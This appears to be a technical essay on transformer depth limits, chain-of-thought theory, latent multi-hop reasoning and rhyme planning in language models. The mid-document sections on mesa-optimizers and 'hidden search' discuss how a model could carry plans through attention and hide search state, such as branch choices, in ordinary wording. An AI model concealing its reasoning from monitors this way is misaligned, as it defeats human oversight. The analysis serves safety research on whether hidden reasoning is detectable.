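After the last epoch, the player with the final segment must give the answer. The forgetting represents the attention mask, and the message budget comes from the attention formula. For each head, a segment contributes a weighted sum of values (d numbers) and a sum of weights (one number). With H × d = 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, 2Hdp is 131,072 bits per token in each layer, far more than a sampled token carries. The players may do unlimited computation on their own, so the limits that follow would hold even if the feed-forward sublayers could compute any function.

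The task is to look up values in L tables, where each lookup depends on the one before. There is a starting value z₀, the tables are z₁ to z_L, and a query w has L−1 parts:

i₁ = z₁(z₀)

i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), and so on up to

i_L = z_L(w_{L−1}, i_{L−1})

The prompt lists the tables in reverse, starting with z_L, and ends with the starting value and the query. This order is essential because a network could otherwise merge two tables into one while reading them, as it can merge two shuffles. Each lookup after the first needs part of the query, which comes later in the prompt, so the positions holding the tables can't attend to it.

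Chen and colleagues prove that an L-layer transformer can't solve this task for every input if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the length of the prompt. For any fixed L, the width of the model has to grow as a power of n. With L+1 layers, it only has to grow as a power of log n. Such a model can use one layer to fetch the starting value and one more for each table. Removing a single layer therefore makes an exponential difference to the width. A one-layer transformer can also solve the task with small width if it writes out the L intermediate results.

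The proof keeps track of tables that the later players can't tell apart. Until the later players have worked out i₁, they don't know which entry of z₂ they need, and the player who holds z₂ can't send the whole table because it far exceeds the message budget. Many versions of the table would therefore have led to the same messages. Chen and colleagues show by induction that this remains true after each epoch for the tables still to be used. After L epochs, many versions of z_L still look identical to the answering player. The set of possible values for i_{L−1} is also still large, so some input requires an entry on which two of these versions differ. The player gives the same answer for both versions, so the answer is wrong for at least one of them.

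A transformer without the mask needs only about log L layers for the same task, because all its positions can attend to the query and merge the tables in pairs. Moving the query to the front of the prompt would seem to let a masked transformer do the same. So in this task, a masked transformer runs out of layers partly because the query comes last.

### What written steps add

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest construction showing how written tokens add to a transformer's power. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one per gate. At each position, the positional encoding contains the type of the next gate and the indices of its two inputs. Attention fetches the values of those inputs from the text, the feed-forward sublayer computes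 the gate, and the model writes the result as a 0 or a 1. The next position can read this result from the bottom layer, so all the layers are available again for each gate.

Each token in this construction carries only one bit, but the text preserves every bit and attention can fetch any of them later. The token channel can therefore support a serial computation of any length. Low capacity per token makes the computation longer but doesn't limit what the model can eventually compute.

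Very short chains add little in theory. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 sequences. A parallel circuit can try all of them at once, check which one the model would have written, and take the answer from there. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a number of tokens proportional to log n doesn't expand the class of problems their transformers can solve. But the circuit needs a separate copy of the computation for each sequence. A real model of fixed size can't make those copies, so two tokens can still take it from eight updates to 20.

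Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, do the same for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and simulate t steps of the machine with t written tokens. They also prove upper limits. Their results for a transformer with a fixed number of layers and an input of length n are:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
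| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with working memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help.

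Extra layers help more with search than extra tokens do. In graph connectivity, one of the simplest search problems, the network has to decide whether any path leads from one node to another. If standard conjectures hold, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve this for directed graphs of every size by writing log n tokens, where n is the input length. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve it without writing any tokens if the number of layers grows in proportion to log n. An extra layer can use the hidden states at all positions in the layer below, whereas an extra token adds a few bits at one position.

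Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to test whether the benefit of written steps could be explained by the extra information they provide during training. As a control, they trained some models to predict the intermediate results without ever getting them back as input. When the task was to square a number repeatedly modulo a prime below 1,000, even a one-layer model succeeded if it wrote out the steps. The control models did worse on this task, on evaluating circuits and on composing permutations, especially when they had few layers. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, shallow control models did well on inputs of moderate length.

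### How far the theorems reach

The theorems describe idealized transformers. Li and colleagues keep numerical precision fixed and allow different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal let precision grow with the logarithm of the input length. For their constructions, they also assume that attention divides its weight equally among the top-scoring positions, that a position can't attend to itself, and that the network uses a slightly generalized form of normalization. Their claims that a transformer can't do something without written tokens mostly depend on unproven conjectures that few complexity theorists doubt.

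The theorem of Chen and colleagues doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, but it applies only to prompts far longer than any used in practice. For a model with H × d = 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, Hdp is 2¹⁶. With one layer, the condition Hdp ≤ n^(1/16) then requires a prompt of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. With two layers, it requires at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. The theorem shows that a model with fewer layers may need to be much wider to do the same task, but it can't be used to predict where a 48-layer model will fail on a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

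All the impossibility results also concern the worst case, so a model that gets one input in a million wrong counts as failing to solve the problem, even if it would still be useful or dangerous in practice. The constructions, in contrast, may overstate what trained models can do, because training may never find the weights they describe.

### The objective needs no token

A mesa-optimizer's objective and its search state face different limits. Every position runs the same weights, so if the weights in some layers score plans by a mesa-objective, they do so at position 5, at position 5,000, and in a new conversation with an empty cache. The model doesn't have to carry the objective from token to token.

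A model can therefore pursue one aim over a long text despite the L-step bound. In the 48-layer example, the model can run a new search of up to eight updates at every position, each for the same objective, and choose the token accordingly. The text records what the model has done so far, so each search starts from the current situation. A thousand of these short searches could look from outside like one long plan being carried out.

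The intermediate results of a search depend on the problem, so the weights can't contain them in advance. The model must compute them, and to go beyond eight updates, it must get them back to the bottom layer. The same applies to some objectives. If a model works out in layer 40 what a particular user wants, the first 40 layers at later positions can't use that result, though they can use a goal stated in the prompt.

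A finished plan is easier to pass on than an unfinished search. If the model settles on a plan by layer 42, layers 43 to 48 at all later positions can read and follow it without the plan having to appear in the text. Researchers have found that real models plan ahead, for example when choosing rhymes. But in the example model, the layers above 42 have room for only one more update, so later positions can carry out a hidden plan but can hardly develop it further.

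### How much hidden search is left

In *goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the users habryka and dxu discuss whether language models can search at all in this sense. habryka is doubtful because he thinks most kinds of search are recurrent, and "transformers just don't seem very recurrent in the relevant way". He could picture a search that runs over a whole answer, but had trouble picturing one within a single forward pass.

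He also argued from how models learn. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text and then receives the real token instead of its own prediction, so it is never rewarded for writing something that would help its later computation. habryka gives the example of an addition too long for one forward pass, where writing a token just to gain serial depth would help. Pretraining doesn't reward this unless the human text happens to contain such tokens.

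The argument doesn't apply to the attention channel. As a commenter on the dialogue explained, training on the error at a later token adjusts the computation at every earlier position that contributed to the prediction. Pretraining therefore rewards a position for computing something that later positions can read, but not for choosing a helpful token. It trains a model to pass information through attention more directly than it trains the model to write down a search state.

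habryka and dxu were writing at the time of GPT-4, when training on whole answers was a small addition to pretraining. habryka expected that even a little of it could change this behaviour. He guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples might teach a model to repeat the problem statement before it dropped out of the context. Developers now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on complete solutions, which rewards any intermediate text that leads to a right answer, including a written search state. This removes much of the training half of his argument. The architectural half still stands, since a longer search now has a better chance of happening, but it happens in the text.

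That is the main reason to think the bound limits hidden search. If a search needs many dependent updates and has no shortcut, the model has to write down its state, and a reader has a chance of noticing. A list of 50 node labels in the middle of an essay would be conspicuous. Spreading 800 bits over 800 tokens of normal prose would be less conspicuous, but the model would first have to learn a code for it, and the paraphrasing experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet found no sign of one. A compact record of branch choices would be harder to spot, because the model could hide twelve bits in the wording of a few sentences.

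dxu thought that a single forward pass could already hold quite a lot. In a large enough model, he argued, there can be enough "time" within the pass for it to consider states beyond the immediate next one. His example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its network outputs move probabilities in one pass, but it learned them by imitating the results of a tree search over 800 positions, so dxu expected its internal computation to look ahead to some extent. He also pointed out that the network continues to improve play when it guides searches much larger than 800 positions. He took this as a sign that a learned step of reasoning, once it combines well with itself, doesn't stop working at the length used in training.

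habryka did not think a single pass was too weak in principle. He granted that one pass could do any task a human can do, but said it might have to be a "really really long forward pass". The two mostly disagreed about how much search fits into a pass of realistic length, and about whether training would put it there.

Parallel methods can fit in far more than the count of eight updates suggests. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a transformer with d layers can decide connectivity for graphs with up to

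2^((d − 20)/2) nodes

With 48 layers, that is 16,384 nodes. The network starts with the pairs of nodes that an edge connects, then doubles the maximum path length every two layers, finding pairs connected by paths of up to two edges, then four, then eight. A search that followed a path of 16,000 edges one node at a time would need 16,000 updates to reach the same answer.

Unlike ordinary language models, the construction uses some attention heads without a mask. Depth also seems to limit this method. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that a fixed number of layers can't solve connectivity for graphs of every size if a common conjecture about circuits is true. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) notes that all known protocols for sparse graphs in a related model of parallel computing appear to need a number of rounds proportional to log n. But because log n grows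 slowly, such a limit would matter only for very large graphs.

Trained models perform worse than their theoretical limits require. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites Saparov and colleagues, who found that the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew. It also cites Fu and colleagues, who found that leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs. The method a model learns may therefore stop working on graphs much smaller than its layers could handle.

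Whether training favours search in the first place depends on the tasks. Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of this. Let P be the total optimization that training can do, N the number of tasks that each need a different strategy, x the amount of optimization the network does itself on each task, and f(x) the cost of producing a network that can do it. Each task then benefits from

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

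As N grows, training has to divide its effort among more tasks, while the network can apply all of x to whichever task it faces. Varied tasks therefore favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues add that x is limited by the computing power available when the network runs. In a transformer, the limit for a single pass depends partly on the number of layers, and writing more tokens raises the overall limit. Some search is still useful within these limits, but a shallow pass should favour wide searches with few rounds and good heuristics for choosing what to examine.

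How much hidden search the example model can do depends heavily on how many layers one update takes. The figure of six is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a general search in a large language model. At 12 layers per update, four updates would fit into a pass, and the model would have to write out the state of the 20-update search four times. At two layers per update, 24 would fit, and the model could run the whole search without writing a token.

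## Two-hop questions whose first answer arrives in too late a layer

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then recall his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the intermediate entity, Lennon, the bridge entity. If the model writes "John Lennon" before answering, the second lookup can start at layer 1. If it has to answer immediately, both lookups must fit into one forward pass, and the second can use only the layers above the one where the first finished.

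Even a model with 32 or 80 layers can fail at two successive lookups. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact the model has learned may be available only in some layers. Suppose layers 5 to 15 hold the fact that Lennon married Ono. If the last word of the question receives Lennon's name in layer 8, the second lookup can still succeed. If the name arrives in layer 18, the layers with the fact have already run, and the model fails unless higher layers hold a second copy.

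*Too Late to Recall* (2025) describes the same problem in models that answer questions about images. Copying feed-forward activations from the original language model into these models helped most in early layers, which suggests that early feed-forward sublayers matter most for recalling facts. Teaching the upper layers the missing facts might help. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training layers 6 to 8 of a model on facts as layer 5 represents them.

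### Finding the layer of each hop

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They tested six models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Pythia with 6.9 and 12 billion.

For each model, the researchers first removed questions that it could answer by a shortcut. A model that continues "The spouse of the performer is" with Yoko Ono is guessing a famous name, since the prompt doesn't mention a song. If it gives the same answer after "The spouse of Imagine is", it may just associate Ono with the song. From the remaining questions, the researchers drew a set of successes and a set of failures for each model. The failures, between 202 and 595 per model, were questions where the model answered each hop correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong.

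To find out what a hidden state contains, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes. They copied the state into a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, and let the model continue. If the model named John Lennon, they counted the state as containing Lennon. They did this for every layer at two positions. In the example, these are "Imagine", the end of the first hop, and "is", where the model has to answer. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared.

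| Model | Layers | Bridge at "Imagine": successes | Bridge at "Imagine": failures | Answer at "is": successes | Answer at "is": failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
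| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge appears in an earlier layer than the answer. Between those layers, information passes from "Imagine" to "is", mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues detected this transfer in 71 to 97% of cases by applying Patchscopes, reading the layers' outputs directly, and blocking attention between the two positions.

The difference between successes and failures is less clear. In four of the models, the bridge appears later in the failures, but only by 0.2 to 3 layers, and in the other two it appears slightly earlier. The averages also leave out every question where Patchscopes never detected the bridge, 22 to 59% of the total depending on the model and the set.

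*Back Attention* (2025) found another sign, in two Llama 3 models, that the bridge can arrive too late. On questions about chains of people, the upper layers at the position of the first relation affected the output more when the models failed than when they succeeded. This would make sense if the bridge arrived later in the failures.

### Copying a late state into an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues then tested whether failures could be corrected by giving the early layers a later result. They call the method back-patching:

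1. Run the question and save the hidden state at one position after a late layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, but at that position replace the state after an earlier layer, say layer 8, with the saved one.
3. Let the network continue from there and check its answer.

Back-patching carries information from a deep layer to a shallow one, which attention can't do. If the chosen position is "Imagine", layer 9 at "is" can read a state that would otherwise be available only from layer 21. The experimenter doesn't have to know that the bridge is Lennon, because the saved state comes from the model's own first run.

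Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. The rate was highest in Pythia 6.9B, where back-patching the state at "Imagine" corrected the answers to 134 of 202 questions.

### What the 66% counts

A question counts as corrected if any pair of layers leads to the right answer. In a model with 32 layers, each question gets 496 attempts, one for each pair of a later and an earlier layer. If every pair had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed for 63% of questions. Real pairs aren't independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar states. A random disturbance will also seldom make a model name Yoko Ono unless she was already a close candidate. Still, a high score under this rule is weak evidence of how well any particular pair works.

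The same rule makes another result look better than it is. Back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers only in the sense that at least one pair of layers left each answer correct. Someone who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which pair to trust. For this reason, Biran and colleagues say their method is not a practical way to answer questions, and they describe the gains as what a model could achieve with the best choice of layers.

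*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) tested Gemma 2 9B on yes-or-no questions about ambiguous words such as "bank", with irrelevant sentences added to make the questions harder. Choosing the best layer to copy from and the best layer to copy into, separately for each pair of questions, raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. No single pair of layers used for all the questions raised it as much, although many gave modest gains. Copying late states into the earliest layers often made the answers worse.

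The effect doesn't seem to be just luck, since adding random noise to the state, with 20 attempts at each layer tested, helped only slightly. Holding the copied state fixed until the layer it came from, so that it received no extra processing on the way, gave similar gains. This suggests that the gains came more from having the finished state available early than from running some layers twice.

*Auto-Patching* (2025) reports results on two-hop questions when a state is copied between layers a fixed five apart. Accuracy was highest when the copied state came from around layers 10 to 12, so the benefit depends on the layer even without a separate search for each question.

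The layers where back-patching worked also complicate the explanation. When Biran and colleagues patched "Imagine" in Llama 2 13B, low source layers worked best. These layers solve the first hop, so some corrections may have come from giving the model a second chance to find Lennon. At "is", copying from upper to lower layers worked best, which fits a second lookup that needed layers that had already run. Tirosh and colleagues cite the 66% as the share of failures that back-patching corrects when the first hop finishes too late. But Biran and colleagues didn't sort the failures by cause, so the figure may also include failures in the first hop itself. The models often had what they needed to answer correctly, but the 66% doesn't measure how often lateness stopped them.

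### How much later positions read from deep layers

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) measures how much later positions rely on the deep-layer hidden states of earlier tokens. In four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz altered the hidden states of all earlier tokens and left the current token's own state unchanged.

One test froze the earlier tokens' states at some layer k, so that all higher layers read those states instead of more processed ones. Another test replaced the states at layer k with random vectors and let the layers above continue from those.

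On questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", freezing roughly the top half of the layers barely reduced accuracy. Substituting random vectors had little effect in the top 30% of layers but reduced accuracy almost to chance in low layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was in the lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was in the top third, because the information about Italy had already reached the last position.

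Other tasks were less forgiving:

- On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, freezing left Mistral 7B's accuracy intact only from layer 30 of 32.
- On sums with single-digit numbers, the model tolerated freezing in the top half, but random vectors only in the top 10% of the layers.
- Removing the attention sublayers from the upper part of the network reduced the same sums to chance level, wherever the removal started.

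These results suggest that the practical limit is often tighter than the architectural one. If a model has learned to collect information about earlier words by layer 20, it may not use a name that first appears in layer 24, even though layer 25 could read it. Lepori and colleagues found a similar cutoff in Gemma 2 9B. Blocking attention to the sentence that clarifies an ambiguous word stopped affecting the answer about halfway through the layers.

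Deep results could still be useful to later positions. Training has little reason to make deep states reusable because few layers remain above them. If early layers could read those states, training might use them differently. Freezing also preserves everything the earlier tokens had computed up to layer k, so it shows only that the task didn't need further processing of those tokens. Finding a capital takes one lookup, so success on that task is weak evidence about longer chains.

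### Composition or association

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without making two lookups, if its training text mentioned the first and last entities together so often that it connects them directly. The filters that Biran and colleagues used catch some of these shortcuts, but invented facts give stronger evidence of two lookups, because no training text can contain the combination.

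Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one from their earlier training. These successes show that models can actually compose two facts in a single pass.

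The failures may have more to do with how fine-tuning stores facts. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught models changed facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new fact but often failed to name the head of state of that person's country. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state at the phrase for the person's country was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of the questions. Replacing that hidden state with the model's own representation of the new entity raised accuracy to about 55%, from 21–28% depending on the training method, so the second lookup worked but had received the wrong country.

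Results on longer chains suggest that models can also answer correctly without taking the hops in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity at layer 5.6, which is inconsistent with the model taking the hops in order. Liu and colleagues propose that the models recall many related facts at once and then select among them.

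Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41% of the four-hop questions for which it could give each fact separately. That is surprisingly high, because much stronger models score close to chance on four-hop questions designed to prevent shortcuts.

### Scores without written reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built such a test for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026). A typical question asks which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The model has to answer immediately. The questions use numbers to connect otherwise unrelated facts, so a model is unlikely to have encountered the combination before. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

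| Model | Text after the question | Two hops | Three hops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Not specified | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | None | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Counting from 1 to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Counting from 1 to 300 | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Counting nearly doubled some scores, even though it adds token positions but no information about the problem.

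Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, but unevenly, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4. The Gemini scores are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the start of each answer and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that this setup substantially overstated the scores at a bit less than 10%. Developers have since released stronger models, so current systems may score higher.

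Scores from different datasets can't be compared directly. In Shi's tests, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got 51 to 55% on two-hop chains from MQuAKE, well above the score of Opus 4 on Greenblatt's questions. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain part of the gap, but MQuAKE's familiar combinations of people, works and countries probably explain much of it.

Greenblatt also tested questions that need several facts but not in sequence. For example, to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death, the model can look up both numbers in parallel. On such sums, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right with the question repeated five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89% with the count to 300. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, the scores fell to 7.3% and 36%. The two sets use slightly different facts, but the main change is one more lookup,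 which can't begin until the model has computed the sum.

Multi-hop questions are much easier when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of the Nobel laureates for every year. With the tables and the question repeated, it answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. A model can use attention to search a table in the prompt at any layer, but it can recall a fact from its weights only in the layers that hold it. The result is consistent with the idea that the location of the facts limits the model more than the number of steps does. But matching entries in a table is also a simpler task, and the repetitions give the model more positions at which to prepare the answer.

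### The same entity at different layers

Shi also tested timing more directly. He took a question's second hop and used a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" some person, in place of the bridge entity's name. At the end of the description, he replaced the hidden state at one layer with the model's own representation of the correct entity, taken from the neutral sentence "This is about" followed by the name. He varied only the layer, keeping the entity and the question the same.

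Without the replacement, the models answered 3 to 6% of the questions correctly. Inserting the entity in the early to middle layers (2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B) raised this to 20 to 26%. Naming the entity in the question gave only 22 to 34%, so the replacement achieved most of the possible improvement. Inserting the same correct entity in late layers failed.

A model can fail the Lennon question even if it has learned both facts and correctly finds the bridge, because the bridge appears only after the layers that could use it. Writing the name down avoids this problem. Opus 4.5 answered fewer than 31% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly when it had to answer immediately, and more than 95% when it could write out its reasoning.

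## Planning a rhyme several words ahead

A result can still help a model choose its words when it arrives too late for a second lookup. In a rhyming couplet, for example, the second line has to make sense and end in the right sound. A model that ignores the sound until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits. It could avoid this by choosing the last word first. Attention would then have to carry that choice to the positions where the model writes the rest of the line, because the word wouldn't be in the text yet.

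### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) looked for such a choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To follow the computation, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward sublayers using 30 million simpler components called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a single word or concept.

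Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated these word features, which then promoted the output "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining sound and topic only at the last word.

An active feature may have no effect on the output, so the researchers also changed the features and let Haiku continue. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing "rabbit" also removed the comparison in the original line, where the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" from a different poem. They tried this at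 each token in turn, and it changed the final word only at the line break.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about clouds and rain, for example, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green." One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

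The 70% measures how often Haiku follows an inserted plan, not how often it makes one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or Haiku may not have planned. They also describe their examples as success cases and say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

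### Where the plan sits on the grid

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's layers, but they can trace a similar plan in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They saved a hidden state from one prompt's run and inserted it at the same layer and position in the other's. If the second line then rhymed with the last word from the run that supplied the state, that state had influenced the rhyme.

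Replacing the state at the rhyme word changed the second line's rhyme when done in the early layers, but lost most of its effect around layer 30. At about the same depth, replacing the state at the line break began to change the rhyme. This effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme. So the information that determines the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break in the middle of the network.

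Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing any single head's output had no measurable effect, but replacing what all five carried from the rhyme word to the line break switched 57% of the lines. Replacing feed-forward outputs at the line break switched none.

If the line break is position n, the plan takes this route:

1. The hidden states at the rhyme word carry its sound up through the lower layers.
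2. At about layer 30, attention copies the sound into the hidden state h(n, 30) at the line break.
3. Layer 31 computes its keys and values from h(n, 30), and the software stores them in the KV cache. The layers above do the same with their own inputs.
4. Later positions can read the plan from layer 31 upwards.

At first, the sampled text contains no information about the planned rhyme, because the line break is the same token in every couplet and here was part of the prompt. The plan remains available as long as the cache is kept, however many words follow, and 32 of the 62 layers at each later position can use it.

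The first 30 layers at those positions can't read the planned word, so they can't use it to look up the facts they store, as with a late bridge entity. A later position also can't change the entry at the line break. To revise the plan, it has to compute a new one from the first line and the words written since, using only its own layers.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, traced how later positions read the plan in another Google model, Gemma 2 9B. They changed the planned rhyme by adding a vector to the line break's hidden state after layer 27. Two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, carried most of the change to later positions. Replacing only these heads' outputs reproduced 59 to 93% of the effect in the four couplets examined. Both heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affected the choice of word only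 at certain points, usually near its end. Feed-forward sublayers in layers 30 to 39 then turned the rhyme into particular words. These steps all happen above layer 27, as the attention channel requires.

### Planning ahead or looking back

A model can also rhyme without planning the rhyme at the line break. When it nears the end of the second line, it can attend to the last word of the first line and find a rhyme. Most of the models Ma and Rui tested seem to work this way. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when Ma and Rui replaced the states in all layers at one position.

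| Model | States replaced at the rhyme word | States replaced at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Each figure comes from just five pairs of prompts, but a separate test with ten rhyme sounds showed the same pattern for the largest model in each family.

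In the largest Qwen and Llama models, Ma and Rui could still predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break by training probes, which are simple classifiers. But the models hardly used this information. It may be there simply because the line break attends to the rhyme word.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that implicit planning is universal. In every model, they could change the rhyme by adding a vector at the last word of the first line. But this also changes the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, so a model that only retrieved that record at the end of the second line would respond the same way. Adding the vector at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. The two papers therefore mostly agree on where the models keep the rhyme, but disagree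 about what counts as a plan.

For a model to count as planning, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that an early representation of a future token influence both that token and the tokens leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call the influence on the future word "forward planning" and the preparation of a suitable context "backward planning". They argue that predicting a future token from a hidden state isn't enough to show planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict the next several numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them.

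Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by removing the first line and the final word of each couplet, then asking the model to supply the final word again. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. For example, a reader can guess "rain" after "And stood for years, enduring sun and" without having seen the first line. In such cases, the wording of the line carries part of the plan back to the bottom layer through the token channel.

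Hanna and Ameisen ran a stricter test on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while it ordinarily rhymes about 60% of the time. The wording before the rhyme changed too. But when they kept steering towards the new rhyme, the model reached it about as often from the original wording as from the new wording, so the new wording hadn't made the rhyme easier to reach.

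These results are compatible if the Qwen models plan a phrase ahead but not a whole line. In the circuits Hanna and Ameisen traced, the model usually begins the second line with little planning. Near the end, it detects that a line of verse is about to finish and attends back to the rhyme. In a few couplets, a feature for a particular word was active slightly earlier, such as one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". Such a phrase would count as preparation in the test by Maar and colleagues, even if the rest of the line were unrelated to the rhyme.

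Very short plans were easier to find. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had failed to write it. The model computes both the planned word and the article at "is", so the plan can influence the article without information moving to another position.

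Size matters within the Qwen family, but it doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B uses it, whereas a Llama model with 70 billion parameters doesn't. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training explains the difference. All of these models are smaller or older than today's leading systems, so these results don't show how far ahead the newest models plan.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

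At the line break, the model only has to predict the first word of the next line, and the rhyme usually reveals little about that word. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two reasons why a hidden state might contain information that helps later:

- Pre-caching means that the model computes something now because later positions will need it, even if it is useless for the next token.
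- Breadcrumbs are features that the model computes to predict the next token and that also happen to help later positions.

Ordinary training can produce both. If θ(i) stands for the weights as used at position i, and loss(j) for the prediction error at position j, training adjusts the weights using

the sum of ∂loss(j)/∂θ(i) over all i ≤ j

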